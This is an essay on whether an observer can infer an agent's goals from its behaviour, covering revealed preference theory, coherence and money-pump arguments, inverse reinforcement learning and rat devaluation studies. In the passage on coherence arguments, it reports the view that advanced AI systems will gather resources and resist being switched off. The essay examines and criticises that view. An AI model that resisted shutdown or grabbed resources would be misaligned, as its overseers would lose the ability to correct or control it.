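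This division of labour is reasonable for someone who wants to know how a tax on pears will affect sales of apples. A critic on Econlib (2006) agreed that findings about one subject cannot refute claims about an unrelated one, just as a study of cats cannot disprove a theorem about prime numbers. But he complained that Gul and Pesendorfer came close to making economics a separate subject by definition.

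Dietrich and List's main reply is that evidence for a theory is different from what the theory is about. Archaeologists dig up pots, but their theories are about how people lived. Similarly, economists could rely entirely on choices and still learn about what people want. There is also no good reason to limit the evidence permanently to choices, since scientists in other fields have often found ways to observe what earlier generations could only guess at. Schipper (2009), in *How Mindless is Standard Economics Really?*, argues that even standard economics has content that no choice procedure can reveal. Hausman (2011), in *Revealed-Preference Theory*, thinks Gul and Pesendorfer misdescribe what economists do, because economists routinely rely on beliefs and subjective preferences.

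The philosopher Johanna Thoma offers a more moderate defence that accepts much of the objection about belief. *In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma 2020) argues that economists must take some account of a person's mind when describing her options, but can still treat her preferences as patterns in her choices. The man in the bathroom chose what he took to be medicine over what he took to be water, so his choice does not reveal an absurd preference for poison over water.

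Thoma proposes two conditions for describing options. The description has to fit what the agent believes about her actions and their consequences, as long as those beliefs are consistent with each other. It also has to include any feature that affects her choices, meaning that in some situation she would choose differently if she believed the feature was absent. In the dinner party example, economists should therefore mention that the apple is the last one, because the guest would take it if he thought there was another. They should leave out the day of the week unless it changes what someone chooses.

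Beck objects that the second condition reintroduces motives. A feature affects the guest's choice because he cares about it, so a list of the features that affect his choices is a list of things he cares about. I think the rule still works as a method, since we could discover by trial that the number of apples matters to the guest without knowing why.

But such a trial would show only that something about the last apple matters to him, not whether he is being kind to the other guests or worrying about what they will think of him.

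### Mental states or summaries of choices

These arguments reflect a disagreement about what a preference is. On the behavioural reading, saying that the woman prefers coffee to tea means that she chooses, or would choose, coffee when she could have tea. On the mental reading, her preference is a state of mind that helps cause the choice. Hausman describes it as a total comparative evaluation, a ranking that takes into account everything she finds relevant, including her duties. This ranking may be hasty or badly informed. Dietrich and List compare such states to electrons, which physicists treat as real although nobody sees them directly.

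The behavioural reading has the advantage of covering many kinds of agent. People choose from habit, impulse, obligation and careful calculation, and economists have used the same models to describe rats and pigeons. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, argues that it makes sense to leave the causes of choice out of a model that has to fit all these cases. Beck replies that a mental reading can be just as general if we define a preference by its role in producing choices, whatever it is made of.

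Thoma also argues that the preferences in economists' models are too specific to be states of mind. Suppose the woman drinks coffee on most mornings because she likes the taste, but drinks tea before an important meeting to keep her nerves steady. To represent her as consistent, we have to say that she ranks options such as "coffee on a morning with no meeting" and "tea on a morning with a meeting". Thoma doubts that people have attitudes towards anything so detailed. On a morning with no meeting, the woman just wants coffee and need not think about meetings. She really wants the taste of coffee and steady nerves, and we have to infer these wants from the pattern of her choices.

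The most common objection to the behavioural reading is that it makes preferences useless as explanations. If preferring coffee is just choosing it, then "she chose coffee because she preferred it" means that she chose it because she chose it. Vredenburgh (2020) answers in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences* that an explanation can also work by bringing many separate choices under one pattern, without naming a cause. This answer is more convincing for a long series of choices than for a single one.

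Beck uses Thoma's example to show that the two readings can lead to different verdicts on the same utility function. Suppose we see the woman only on quiet mornings and give her a function that always ranks coffee above tea. The function summarises every choice we have seen, but it is wrong as an account of what produces her choices, because a meeting would have changed them. A defender of the behavioural reading can reply that her preferences also include what she would choose. But Hausman points out that we predict hypothetical choices rather than observe them. He thinks the prediction rests on a disposition to choose coffee if she believes it is available, and he counts that disposition as mental.

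Guala rejects both readings and treats preferences as dispositions that depend on beliefs and can have different causes in different agents. On this view, committees, animals and robots can have preferences without minds like ours. Hausman accepts the point about other agents and limits his own account to human preferences.

The four-step argument needs a preference to be more than a summary of past choices. Premise 3 counts something as a goal only if it guides what the agent does. A record of what the woman drank last week cannot guide what she does this morning, though a disposition or a state of mind might. So an economist who accepts only the behavioural reading can describe all her choices accurately without saying whether she has a goal in the sense of premise 3.

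### From a ranking to a goal

Suppose the neighbour from the first morning has watched the woman for a year. He assumes that her tastes have not changed, knows what she believes about buses and forecasts, and describes her options as she sees them. He can then work out how she ranks many of them. For example, she prefers the early bus with the book to the late bus with the book, and either of those to keeping the book another week. This is some of what he should be able to learn if the identification claim is true, and he could use it to predict what she will do next Thursday.

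An observer who sees what someone chooses may still not know what that person is after. The abstract of *Private and Public Preferences* (1990) describes a man who joins a riot against the government. His choice shows, trivially, that he would rather riot than stay at home. It would be a mistake to conclude that he wants a new government, since he may just think it dangerous to stay on the sidelines.

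We could try to separate these by watching him when it is safe to stay at home. If he stays in, fear was probably his reason. But that test works only if he believes it is safe, so we need to know something about his beliefs before we can learn about his goal. Zambrano shows in *Testable implications of subjective expected utility theory* that when an observer sees only a sequence of actions and knows neither the agent's payoffs nor its beliefs, any sequence fits some agent that maximises utility under uncertainty.

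The woman's neighbour is in a better position because he knows quite a lot about her. Even so, he cannot tell from his ranking of buses and books what she would do if the library offered to collect the book from her home. If she only wants the book returned, she will probably accept. If she also likes the ride along the river, she may take the bus anyway. The ranking he has made so far could be the same in both cases.

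## Why behaviour alone does not settle what the goal is

The woman's neighbour could find out whether she likes the bus ride by watching what she does when the library offers to collect her book. Suppose he had her complete policy, a list of what she would do in every situation she could meet. He would have nothing left to learn by watching her, but he still couldn't work out from the list alone what she wants. Any list of behaviour fits some utility function, even the behaviour of something that wants nothing, and many different wants, including opposite ones, could have produced the same list.

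### A utility function for a twitching robot

Shah's recipe for fitting a utility function to any behaviour, in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, is very short. Let *h* be everything that has happened so far and *a* the agent's next action. Then let

*U*(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the agent's policy is to do *a* after *h*, and 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows its policy scores 1 at every step, which is the most it could score.

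One of Shah's examples is a robot that constantly twitches. Suppose it twitches left first, and after that always twitches to the side opposite its last twitch. A sequence scores one point for each twitch that follows this rule. Over three steps, left-right-left scores 3. Left-left-right scores 2, because only the second twitch breaks the rule. Three twitches to the right score 0. Of the eight possible sequences, only the one the robot performs scores 3.

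A commenter on the post noticed that the recipe can fail if the agent's actions affect how long it runs. Suppose the robot's battery lasts three steps, but the robot could spend the first step plugging itself in and then run for nine more. Its policy is to twitch instead. Plugging itself in would score 0, but twitching for the next nine steps would bring its total to 9 instead of 3. An agent that maximised *U* would therefore plug itself in, which this robot doesn't do. Giving the agent 0 at every step after its first departure from the policy fixes this. Shah assumed that the agent runs for ever, in which case both versions work.

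The recipe also covers Shah's agent that picks actions beginning with the letter "A", and an agent whose response to each possible history is random but fixed in advance. A twitching robot would be easy to build, but nobody could build the random agent to run for long. It would have to store a separate response to each possible history, and with two possible twitches there are 2³⁰⁰ histories of 300 steps, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

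We can't conclude that the twitching robot has a goal. We have to know its policy before we can write down *U*, so *U* doesn't help us predict its next twitch. A goal would also have to guide the robot, which might contain only a motor and a timer. So Shah's recipe doesn't support the minimal claim. It doesn't count against the claim either, because the robot doesn't select its twitches for a reason.

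### Why a capable agent might have to be consistent

Many writers on artificial intelligence have nevertheless hoped to learn something about capable agents from utility theory. Their reasoning starts from agents whose preferences go in a circle, such as one that prefers bananas to apples, carrots to bananas and apples to carrots. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) describes such an agent paying a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. It now has the apple it started with and three pennies fewer. If its preferences are still the same, it will pay to go round again. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump.

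Bales reconstructs a general argument from the work of Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky. It relies on a theorem that an agent acts as if it were maximising expected utility when its preferences among uncertain prospects meet four conditions:

- **Completeness:** given any two prospects, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
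- **Independence:** if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble that might yield A to the same gamble with B in place of A.
- **Continuity:** if it prefers A to B and B to C, then it prefers some gamble between A and C to B, and prefers B to some other gamble between them.

According to the argument, anyone can lead an agent that breaks one of these conditions into trades that guarantee a loss. Developers will work hard to make advanced AI systems competent, and a competent system won't fall for such trades. So advanced systems will act as if they were maximising expected utility. People who accept this have often inferred that such systems will pursue goals, gather resources and resist being switched off.

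### Snapshots and histories

Shah objects that if every behaviour maximises some utility function, then we can't predict anything about what a system will do from knowing that it maximises one. Even the apple trader can be described as preferring a banana to an apple at noon, a carrot to a banana at one o'clock, and an apple to a carrot at two. On that description, its preferences are consistent and it has spent its three pennies on getting what it wanted. An economist can do the same for the dinner guest who declines the last apple, by redescribing his options.

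Redescriptions like this are sometimes reasonable. Grace points out that someone who pays to fly to Paris and pays again to fly home ends up back where she started with less money, but the airline has not exploited her, because she wanted to spend some time in Paris.

In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), Richard Ngo examines what would have to count as an outcome for the argument to work. He distinguishes preferences about the state of the world at one instant from preferences about its whole history. His example is an agent that pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. If outcomes are whole histories, neither these choices nor any others could show that the agent is inconsistent, because it may simply prefer histories in which it makes them.

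If outcomes are momentary states, the round trip looks inconsistent, because the agent could have stayed in San Francisco without paying. But this interpretation rules out some ordinary goals. Ngo imagines an author who wants at least one person to read her book every year for a thousand years. A snapshot of the world might not show whether she succeeded, since the records for earlier years may be lost or false. Shah suggested to him the example of a musician who wants to play a whole song, and wouldn't want to play just the last note while falsely believing he had played the rest.

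Ngo adds that an agent never returns to exactly the same state. The traveller comes home older and with new memories. We usually ignore such differences. If you refuse an ice cream and accept the same offer a second later, most people will think you inconsistent, even though you now remember refusing it. But we can't work out from the four conditions which differences to ignore. Ngo later lost confidence in the details of his two definitions, though he stood by the general point.

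So we have to decide what the agent could plausibly care about before we can use the argument to learn anything about its behaviour. Bales agrees, and suggests that researchers might find suitable limits on an AI system's utility function by studying how people build current systems, or by arguing that successful agents tend to have simple utility functions. They would also need to limit what the system could believe, since strange enough beliefs can rationalise almost any behaviour. But by then they would already know a lot about the system's goals, and Bales wonders whether this knowledge might be more useful than expected utility theory.

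### The egg and the wedding album

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley objects to an earlier step. He examined the theorems that people cite in support of the argument and found that none of them shows that an agent must act as if it were maximising expected utility or else risk ending up with something worse by its own standards. The theorem about the four conditions doesn't mention losses. Other results concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns policies that do worse than some alternative, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

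To fill the gap, someone would have to show that breaking each condition exposes an agent to a money pump. Thornley concentrates on completeness. Suppose a woman has to choose between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, and she prefers neither. If she were indifferent, as the woman buying soup was between the tins, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it. But she may well still have no preference, in which case she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and her preferences are incomplete.

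A money pump for her would work as follows. She is first offered the egg with a dollar. If she turns it down, she chooses between the album and the egg alone. She might turn down the first offer because she does not prefer the egg with a dollar to the album, and then take the egg alone because she does not prefer the album to it. She would then have given up a dollar for nothing.

Thornley thinks she can avoid this by following a rule never to take something she likes less than something she has already turned down. The rule requires her to take the album at the second choice, which violates none of her preferences. He argues that an agent that follows this rule is immune to every money pump for completeness if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what trades are coming, and it can work out what it would do later.

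Defenders of the money pump object that by the second choice, the egg with the dollar is no longer available, so she has no reason to let it influence her. The objection is reasonable if the question is what she rationally ought to do. But Thornley is more interested in predicting what advanced artificial agents will do, and an agent could follow his rule whether or not rationality requires it.

Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness works when the aim is just to model behaviour. He thinks continuity is the weakest of the four conditions. An agent that breaks it might pay a penny to avoid any risk of some disaster, however small, which may be unwise but is not a guaranteed loss.

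Thornley's conclusion that an agent with incomplete preferences cannot maximise expected utility is compatible with Shah's recipe, which covers every agent. Thornley means that no utility function can represent the woman's preferences between the egg and the album. Shah's function would assign the highest utility to the history in which she turns down the egg with the dollar and then takes the album. It would fit her behaviour without capturing the gap in her preferences.

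### How strong is the pressure to be consistent?

Even if inconsistent preferences expose an agent to losses, a capable agent may not bother to remove them. Bales observes that an agent loses nothing to a money pump if nobody operates it. An exploiter would have to know the agent's preferences, own the goods it wants, and be unable to cheat it more easily by lying. Company boards face strong commercial competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. Suppose Alice ranks three plans, from best to worst, as X, Y, Z, Bob ranks them Y, Z, X, and Carol ranks them Z, X, Y. The board will prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each by two votes to one.

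Consistency also has drawbacks. An agent that represents the world in fine detail cannot feasibly calculate expected utility exactly, and the effort of making an agent consistent could go into teaching it something more useful, such as how financial markets work. Bales concludes that capable systems will probably be pushed towards maximising expected utility but may not come very close to it.

Grace had already defended a similar conclusion. She grants that a utility function can rationalise anything an agent does, but argues that consistency depends on the agent's actual preferences and beliefs as well as its behaviour. She imagines an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that includes morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and can't go to the morning classes.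 An observer could suppose that the program enjoys agreeing to things. But if it really prefers that its user have a good membership and keep his money, then it is wasting money by its own standards, and both the program and its makers have a reason to change it.

She compares the case to two couples in parked cars. One couple are happy to sit there, while the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. Both cars are stationary, but the couple who disagree will probably settle the matter and drive off.

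Grace also argues that an agent which removes an inconsistency will probably end up with an ordinary goal. An agent that valued a red ball at anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls might settle on twelve, but it is unlikely to start wanting one exact sequence of balls for its own sake. An agent with more consistent goals will also waste less effort working against itself. Grace does not claim to know how strong the pressure towards consistency is, and she notes that people remain inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years.

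In the discussion of Grace's post, Ngo replied that nobody has explained well enough what it means for a real agent to have preferences apart from its behaviour. He compared utility to the health points of characters in computer games. We can prove theorems about health points, and they are clearly related to health, but a doctor designing an artificial liver should not try to maximise its health points. Daniel Kokotajlo answered that health points would be very useful if they helped doctors decide whom to treat first. Ngo agreed, but thought that people who design AI systems are more like the doctor designing a liver.

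Shah clarified in the same discussion that he objected to inferring that a highly intelligent system must care about something. He did not object to an argument that starts from an agent that cares about fairly simple things. Grace then distinguished having goals weakly, which requires only some drive towards something at least some of the time, from having them strongly, which means pursuing outcomes consistently and effectively. Shah accepted that consistency might move an agent from having goals weakly to having them strongly, but both were unsure how large the effect would be.

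Their distinction resembles the one between thin and demanding senses of "goal". If the four-step argument succeeds, it supplies, only for agents that act deliberately, the starting point that Shah says intelligence alone does not guarantee. Pressure towards consistency might then turn a thin goal into a more demanding one. Nobody has settled how often this happens, and posts in 2026 still linked to Shah's essay, including *Chess bots do not have goals* and *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all*.

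### Many rewards for one policy

Suppose we do know that an agent wants something and is good at getting it. Researchers who study inverse reinforcement learning try to infer such an agent's goal from its behaviour. They represent the goal as a reward function, which gives a number to each state the agent can be in, and assume that the agent maximises its total reward over time, with later rewards usually counting for less. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell showed that many reward functions fit the same policy.

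Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state the result as follows. A policy π is optimal for a reward function *R* exactly when, for every action *a*,

(*P*π − *P*ₐ)(*I* − γ*P*π)⁻¹*R* ≥ 0.

Here *P*π and *P*ₐ are tables of the chances of moving between states when the agent follows its policy and when it takes action *a*. *I* is the identity matrix, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 by which the agent discounts rewards at each step. The inequality means that the agent can never do better by taking another action once and then returning to its policy.

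A cat can be in the kitchen or the garden, and its policy is to go to the garden and stay there. Let *k* and *g* be its rewards for a minute in each place, and let the discount factor γ be ½. A cat that stays in the garden gets *g* + *g*/2 + *g*/4 and so on, for a total of 2*g*. If it spends the first minute in the kitchen and then goes out, it gets *k* + *g*. So its policy is optimal whenever 2*g* is at least *k* + *g*, which means *g* is at least *k*. This holds if the rewards for the kitchen and the garden are 0 and 1, but also if they are 0 and 100, or −5 and −4.

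Both values of *R* could also be 0. Setting *R* to 0 everywhere always satisfies the inequality, because the left side is then 0 for any policy. A cat that doesn't care where it is has no reason to act differently from how it does. Watching it in a different house would not help, since a cat with no preferences could behave in any way there too. Afriat's theorem has a similar problem, which economists avoid by assuming that shoppers want more of what is on sale. Behaviour alone can't prove that an agent wants anything, because an indifferent agent could behave in the same way.

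Some other differences between reward functions do not matter. Adding the same number to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, never changes what the agent should do. Amin and Singh compare this to measuring rewards in cents instead of dollars. But other differences would matter in a new environment. In one of their examples, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square *x*, passing through another square *y* when a shortest path allows it. The agent may want only to reach *x*, or it may also get a smaller reward at *y*. An experimenter can move the walls to find out whether it will go out of its way for *y*. The agent does value *y*, and prefers it to *x* when *x* is at least eleven steps away and *y* is at most four.

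### Choosing the test environments

The neighbour would be running an experiment like this if he persuaded the library to collect the woman's book. Amin and Singh showed how much an experimenter could learn with complete control over the effects of the agent's actions.

The experimenter first sorts the states into pairs and lets the agent choose one from each pair. One experiment can test all the pairs at once, so each experiment halves the number of candidates for the best state. The experimenter finds the worst state in the same way. Then, for each remaining state, the agent chooses between staying there and taking a gamble between the best state and the worst. The first gamble has even odds, and the next experiment offers better odds if the agent prefers to stay or worse odds if it prefers the gamble. Each round halves the uncertainty about how much the agent values each state.

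The number of experiments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states and of the required precision. For 100 states, the experimenter needs about seven experiments to find the best state, seven to find the worst, and seven to place all the others to within a hundredth of the distance between the best and the worst. So about 21 experiments would recover the agent's reward function, apart from the choice of units, unless the agent is indifferent to everything.

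Amin and Singh admit that no real experimenter has this much control. They also studied an experimenter who can only build walls in a grid of 100 squares. One square was worth 10 to the agent, five were worth 1, and the rest were worth nothing. When the researchers used a single maze and a standard method of choosing among the rewards that fit the agent's behaviour, even the best combination of maze and method they tried got the value of at least one square wrong by more than 5. They proposed choosing each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining possible rewards as possible, and proved that this approach needs only slightly more mazes than the best possible method.

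Varying the environment is most useful when we want to predict how an agent will behave somewhere new. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that most earlier work aimed only to copy an agent's behaviour in the environments where researchers had observed it, and any reward that fits the behaviour is enough for that. A cleaning robot trained on the cat's movements could learn where to expect the cat without learning why the cat likes the garden. To predict what the cat will do when it rains, the robot would need to learn whether the cat goes out for the sun or for the birds.

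### A competent agent and its opposite

All of these results assume that the agent is good at getting what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what we can infer without that assumption. They describe an agent by a reward function and a planner that turns the rewards into behaviour. The planner may be perfectly rational or have any mixture of bias and error.

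Suppose someone always takes tea when offered tea or coffee. At least three descriptions fit.

| Agent | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | How it chooses | Takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent, wants tea | 1 | −1 | Highest reward | Tea |
| Perfectly incompetent, wants coffee | −1 | 1 | Lowest reward | Tea |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Tea, whatever the rewards | Tea |

The first two agents want opposite things, but their choices are identical. They would remain identical in any other environment, because an agent that reliably does the worst thing for its own goal behaves like one that reliably does the best thing for the opposite goal. So we could not tell them apart with Amin and Singh's experiments. Asking them would not help either if what they say is part of their behaviour, since someone who always does the worst thing for getting coffee would not tell us that she wants it.

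Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy when given that reward function. One such planner ignores the rewards and always produces that policy, like the indifferent tea drinker. So even if we knew everything an agent would do, we could not rule out any reward function without assuming something about how the agent plans.

This uncertainty matters to anyone who wants to help the agent. Suppose a host has to bring the guest a drink and knows only that her rewards lie between −1 and 1. If he brings the wrong drink, her reward could be as much as 2 lower than with the right one. If he chooses by tossing a coin, her expected loss could still be 1, half the worst case. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, in general, no strategy can guarantee an expected loss of less than half the worst case.

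### Why simplicity does not choose

When several theories fit all their data, scientists tend to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a description by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. By that measure, the descriptions of the two tea drinkers with opposite goals are about equally simple. Reversing the sign of the rewards and the direction of the choice turns one description into the other, and this adds very little to the program.

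Some of the simplest descriptions that fit a person's behaviour are also among the least informative. Once we have a program for her policy, we can add a few lines saying that she is indifferent and just follows it. Or we can say that she is perfectly rational and gets a reward of 1 for following it, which is a version of Shah's recipe. No description that fits can be much shorter than these, because they all have to reproduce the policy.

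A more realistic description of a person would probably be longer, because it would have to say when she makes mistakes and how large they are. For example, psychologists have found that people will pay different amounts for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full description of someone's planning would need many such details. Armstrong and Mindermann present this part of their case as a conjecture supported by mostly qualitative arguments. Their other results about simplicity assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the true description of a person is a single character.

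People constantly judge one another's goals and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They argue that nobody could learn these "normative assumptions" from observation alone, but they do not conclude that we can never know what people want.

Smith's account of desire is one such assumption. He held that wanting tea disposes a person to get it. If so, a state that always leads someone away from coffee is not a desire for coffee, and the perfectly incompetent agent in the table does not want coffee. This seems a sensible use of "want", and premise 3 also requires that an agent favour its goals, not merely respond to them. But this rules out only total failure, and many ordinary failures remain possible. A man who has smoked every day for ten years may want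 to smoke, or he may want to stop and keep giving in. Smith's account allows both, because a stronger disposition can override a weaker one without removing it.

Researchers often assume instead that people are noisily rational: they usually choose what they want but sometimes make random errors, and are less likely to make serious ones. On this assumption, someone who takes tea nine times out of ten probably prefers it. But as Armstrong and Mindermann note, the method goes wrong when people repeat the same mistake. The smoker's thousands of cigarettes would count as overwhelming evidence that he wants to smoke. Other researchers have inferred a person's preferences together with particular errors, such as giving too much weight to the near future. This would help with the smoker if his error is of a kind they included.

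### The same goal with different beliefs

Even if we knew an agent's goal and that it planned well, we might not be able to predict what it would do in a new situation, because that also depends on what it believes about the world. Suppose a robot delivers parcels in a warehouse at night. A lamp was on during 70% of its trips. The robot delivered the parcel on 90% of the trips when the lamp was on and 50% of the trips when it was off. The robot has never been able to control the lamp, but tonight we give it a switch.

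We cannot tell from the record whether switching on the lamp will help. Perhaps the robot sees better in the light. Or perhaps the lamp was on only when the caretaker was in the building, and the robot did well because he opened the doors, even though the glare made its job harder. We have no record of how each trip would have gone with the lamp switched the other way.

Bellot, Richens and Everitt use this kind of gap in one of the proofs in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025). They construct a model of the world that matches all the observed interactions. The record doesn't include cases in which some feature takes a value it would not have taken by itself, so they are free to choose the outcomes in those cases. They choose 0 for one setting of the feature and 1 for the other, which makes the feature's effect as unfavourable as the record allows.

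We can do the same for the lamp. If every unrecorded trip would have failed with the lamp on, always keeping it on gives a success rate of 0.7 × 0.9, or 63%. If every unrecorded trip would have succeeded with the lamp off, always keeping it off gives 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7, or 85%. On these assumptions, the lamp lowers the success rate by 22 percentage points. The opposite assumptions give 93% with the lamp on and 15% with it off, so the lamp raises the rate by 78 points. Both sets of assumptions fit every trip the robot has made.

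Two robots with the same goal, skill and record could therefore do opposite things at the switch, one turning the lamp on because it thinks the light helps and the other leaving it off because it blames the glare. Both want to deliver parcels, so the difference in what they do is not evidence that only one of them has that goal.

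## Telling goal pursuit from behaviour that resembles it

We stipulated that both parcel robots want to deliver parcels. If we found such a robot and knew nothing about it, a thousand successful deliveries would not prove that it wanted anything, because any behaviour fits some utility function and a machine with no goals could make the same trips. An observer would need other evidence, which could come from interfering with the robot's usual way of succeeding and watching what it does, finding out how it came to behave as it does, or examining its internal workings.

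### A robot that shoots at blue things

In *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, Alexander (2011) imagines a robot with a camera and a laser. It rolls forward, scanning with its camera, and fires wherever the level of blue in the image passes a threshold. Someone watching would probably say that it wants to rid the world of blue objects.

Now suppose a grey projector in the room casts a hologram of a blue object. The robot fires at the hologram on every visit, and the beam passes straight through each time. Destroying the projector would reduce the amount of blue in the room, but the robot ignores it because it is grey. Next, someone fits a lens over the robot's camera that makes blue things look yellow and yellow things look blue. The robot goes on firing at whatever looks blue, which now means yellow things. It doesn't resist the lens, remove it or correct for it.

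Alexander concludes that the robot executes a behaviour and isn't trying to minimise anything. We could redefine its goal as minimising whatever looks blue through its current camera, except for holograms, but he thinks that would just be overfitting. If a government department built the robot to attack terrorists in blue uniforms, the goal was the department's. He adds that even a robot with human intelligence, if it could learn about itself only by watching what it did, would mistakenly conclude, like everyone else, that it was trying to minimise blue. It would then be horrified to find itself shooting at yellow things.

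In the discussion of Alexander's post, Wei Dai described a second robot that behaves identically. It pictures the world as a flat grid of coloured cells, always predicts that shooting a blue cell will change its colour, and prefers fewer blue cells. This robot does compare outcomes, but it keeps firing at the hologram because its crude picture of the world never improves. So the hologram test can't distinguish a robot without a goal from one with a goal and fixed false beliefs. To tell them apart, we would have to look inside the robot for these predictions.

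The test is more useful on something that can learn. Another participant said that the decisions of Alexander's robot don't depend on how they affect the future. A learner that wanted fewer blue things would stop shooting at the hologram once it noticed that shooting achieved nothing.

Alexander's robot is not a counterexample to the minimal claim, because it never chooses firing over an alternative. Dai's robot more plausibly acts deliberately, provided that a program that compares two predictions can count as having a reason.

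### Deliberation done in advance

In ordinary surroundings, Alexander's robot fires at sensible targets because its engineers worked out in advance how it should behave. Sourbut (2022) argues more generally, in *Breaking Down Goal-Directed Behaviour*, that natural and artificial systems suited to a particular setting can behave as if they were deliberating without having any mechanism for deliberation. The process that produced them has already found behaviour that works in that setting and turned it into a reflex.

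Sourbut gives examples in a companion essay, *Deliberation Everywhere*, which divides deliberation into proposing options, promoting some over others, and acting on the result. Anything that has only one option to propose merely reacts, as a Venus flytrap does when it snaps shut. Sourbut calls natural selection the "slow outer deliberator", because many variants arise and the ones that work persist. A foraging ant colony also deliberates in this sense. Individual ants try different paths, and chemical trails draw more workers to the paths that lead to food, although no single ant needs to compare anything.

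This is a much looser sense of deliberation than the one in the four-step argument. Natural selection keeps some variants only because they leave more offspring, and nobody favours them. So we can't trace the flytrap's behaviour back to somebody's goal, as we can with the blue robot's.

We also can't reliably tell from good results whether a system compared options. Sourbut's example is gradient descent, the procedure that trains most neural networks. At each step, it calculates and makes one small change that should reduce the network's errors. Under the right conditions, it does as well as a process that tries many random changes and keeps the best. Observing a system in unfamiliar settings usually helps to distinguish a reflex from a decision, because whatever earlier deliberation shaped the reflex did not prepare it for those settings.

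People deliberate in advance too. The woman with the library book may have worked out years ago that the early bus is better, and may now walk to the stop on Thursdays without thinking. Suppose the library told her she could keep the book, and she still found herself at the stop with it in her bag. We would suspect that habit had brought her there much more than any wish to return the book. Psychologists have run a similar test on rats.

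### When the reward turns bad

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them a second kind whether or not they pressed. Then they taught one group to dislike the food it had worked for and a control group to dislike the free food. Finally, they let the rats press the lever again, but pressing no longer produced food.

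The rats that had come to dislike the lever's food pressed less than the control group. This happened whether the rats had received the two foods on separate days or alternately within each session. A later test confirmed that the two groups' aversions were about equally strong.

Withholding the food during the test was essential. If the lever had still delivered it, the rats might have pressed less simply because something unpleasant now followed each press. Without the food, they could rely only on what they had learned earlier. The control group rules out the possibility that acquiring an aversion to any food makes rats press less.

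In Davidson's terms, the experimenters changed the rats' pro-attitude towards the food without changing anything the rats had learned about the lever, and the rats pressed less. This drop is evidence that they had been pressing to get the food. A record of ordinary lever presses could not provide that evidence. If training had only given the rats a tendency to press whenever they saw the lever, disliking the food should not have weakened that tendency.

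Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) explain in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* that experimenters create the aversion by letting rats eat and then injecting them with lithium chloride, which makes them ill. In some earlier studies, rats that fell ill once after drinking sugar solution pressed the lever less only if they tasted the solution again before the test. They apparently had to discover that they now found it disgusting. However, Robert Rescorla had found that rats pressed less even without a second taste.

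Balleine and colleagues suspected that the difference depended on how close an action was to the reward. They trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, or the reverse. After the sugar solution, half the rats were injected at once and half six hours later, too late to connect the illness with the sugar. At the test, the rats injected at once performed the second action less than the others did, but the first action no less. In another experiment, tasting the sugar again reduced the first action as well. So a rat that goes on pressing may still be working for the sugar, rather than acting out of habit, because it has not yet discovered that it no longer likes it.

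Experimenters can also reduce the value of a food by letting animals have their fill of it. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026), mice spent 45 minutes drinking either the flavour they had earned by pressing a lever or a different flavour. Mice with limited training pressed less after drinking the earned flavour.

Psychologists call a rat's pressing goal-directed when it follows the food's current value and habitual when it does not. Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, credit Adams with discovering that extensively trained rats no longer press less when the food's value falls, and say that later researchers replicated this many times.

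But overtraining doesn't always have this effect. Rescorla and Colwill (1985) reported the opposite in *Instrumental responding remains sensitive to reinforcer devaluation after extensive training*. The effect also didn't appear overall in *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* (2022). Rats in that study pressed a lever for alcohol, and they pressed less if they had just had some, both after 50 training sessions and after at least 100. With the extra training, some rats became less sensitive to the alcohol's value, but others became more sensitive or stayed about the same.

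The results for people are mixed as well. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues trained people to press buttons for snacks, then let them eat one of the snacks until they were tired of it. People with one day's training pressed less for that snack afterwards, but people with three days' training did not. In 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported that they had tried to produce such habits through longer training in five experiments and failed each time. So we can't assume that an action has become a habit in the psychologists' sense just because a person has repeated it many times.

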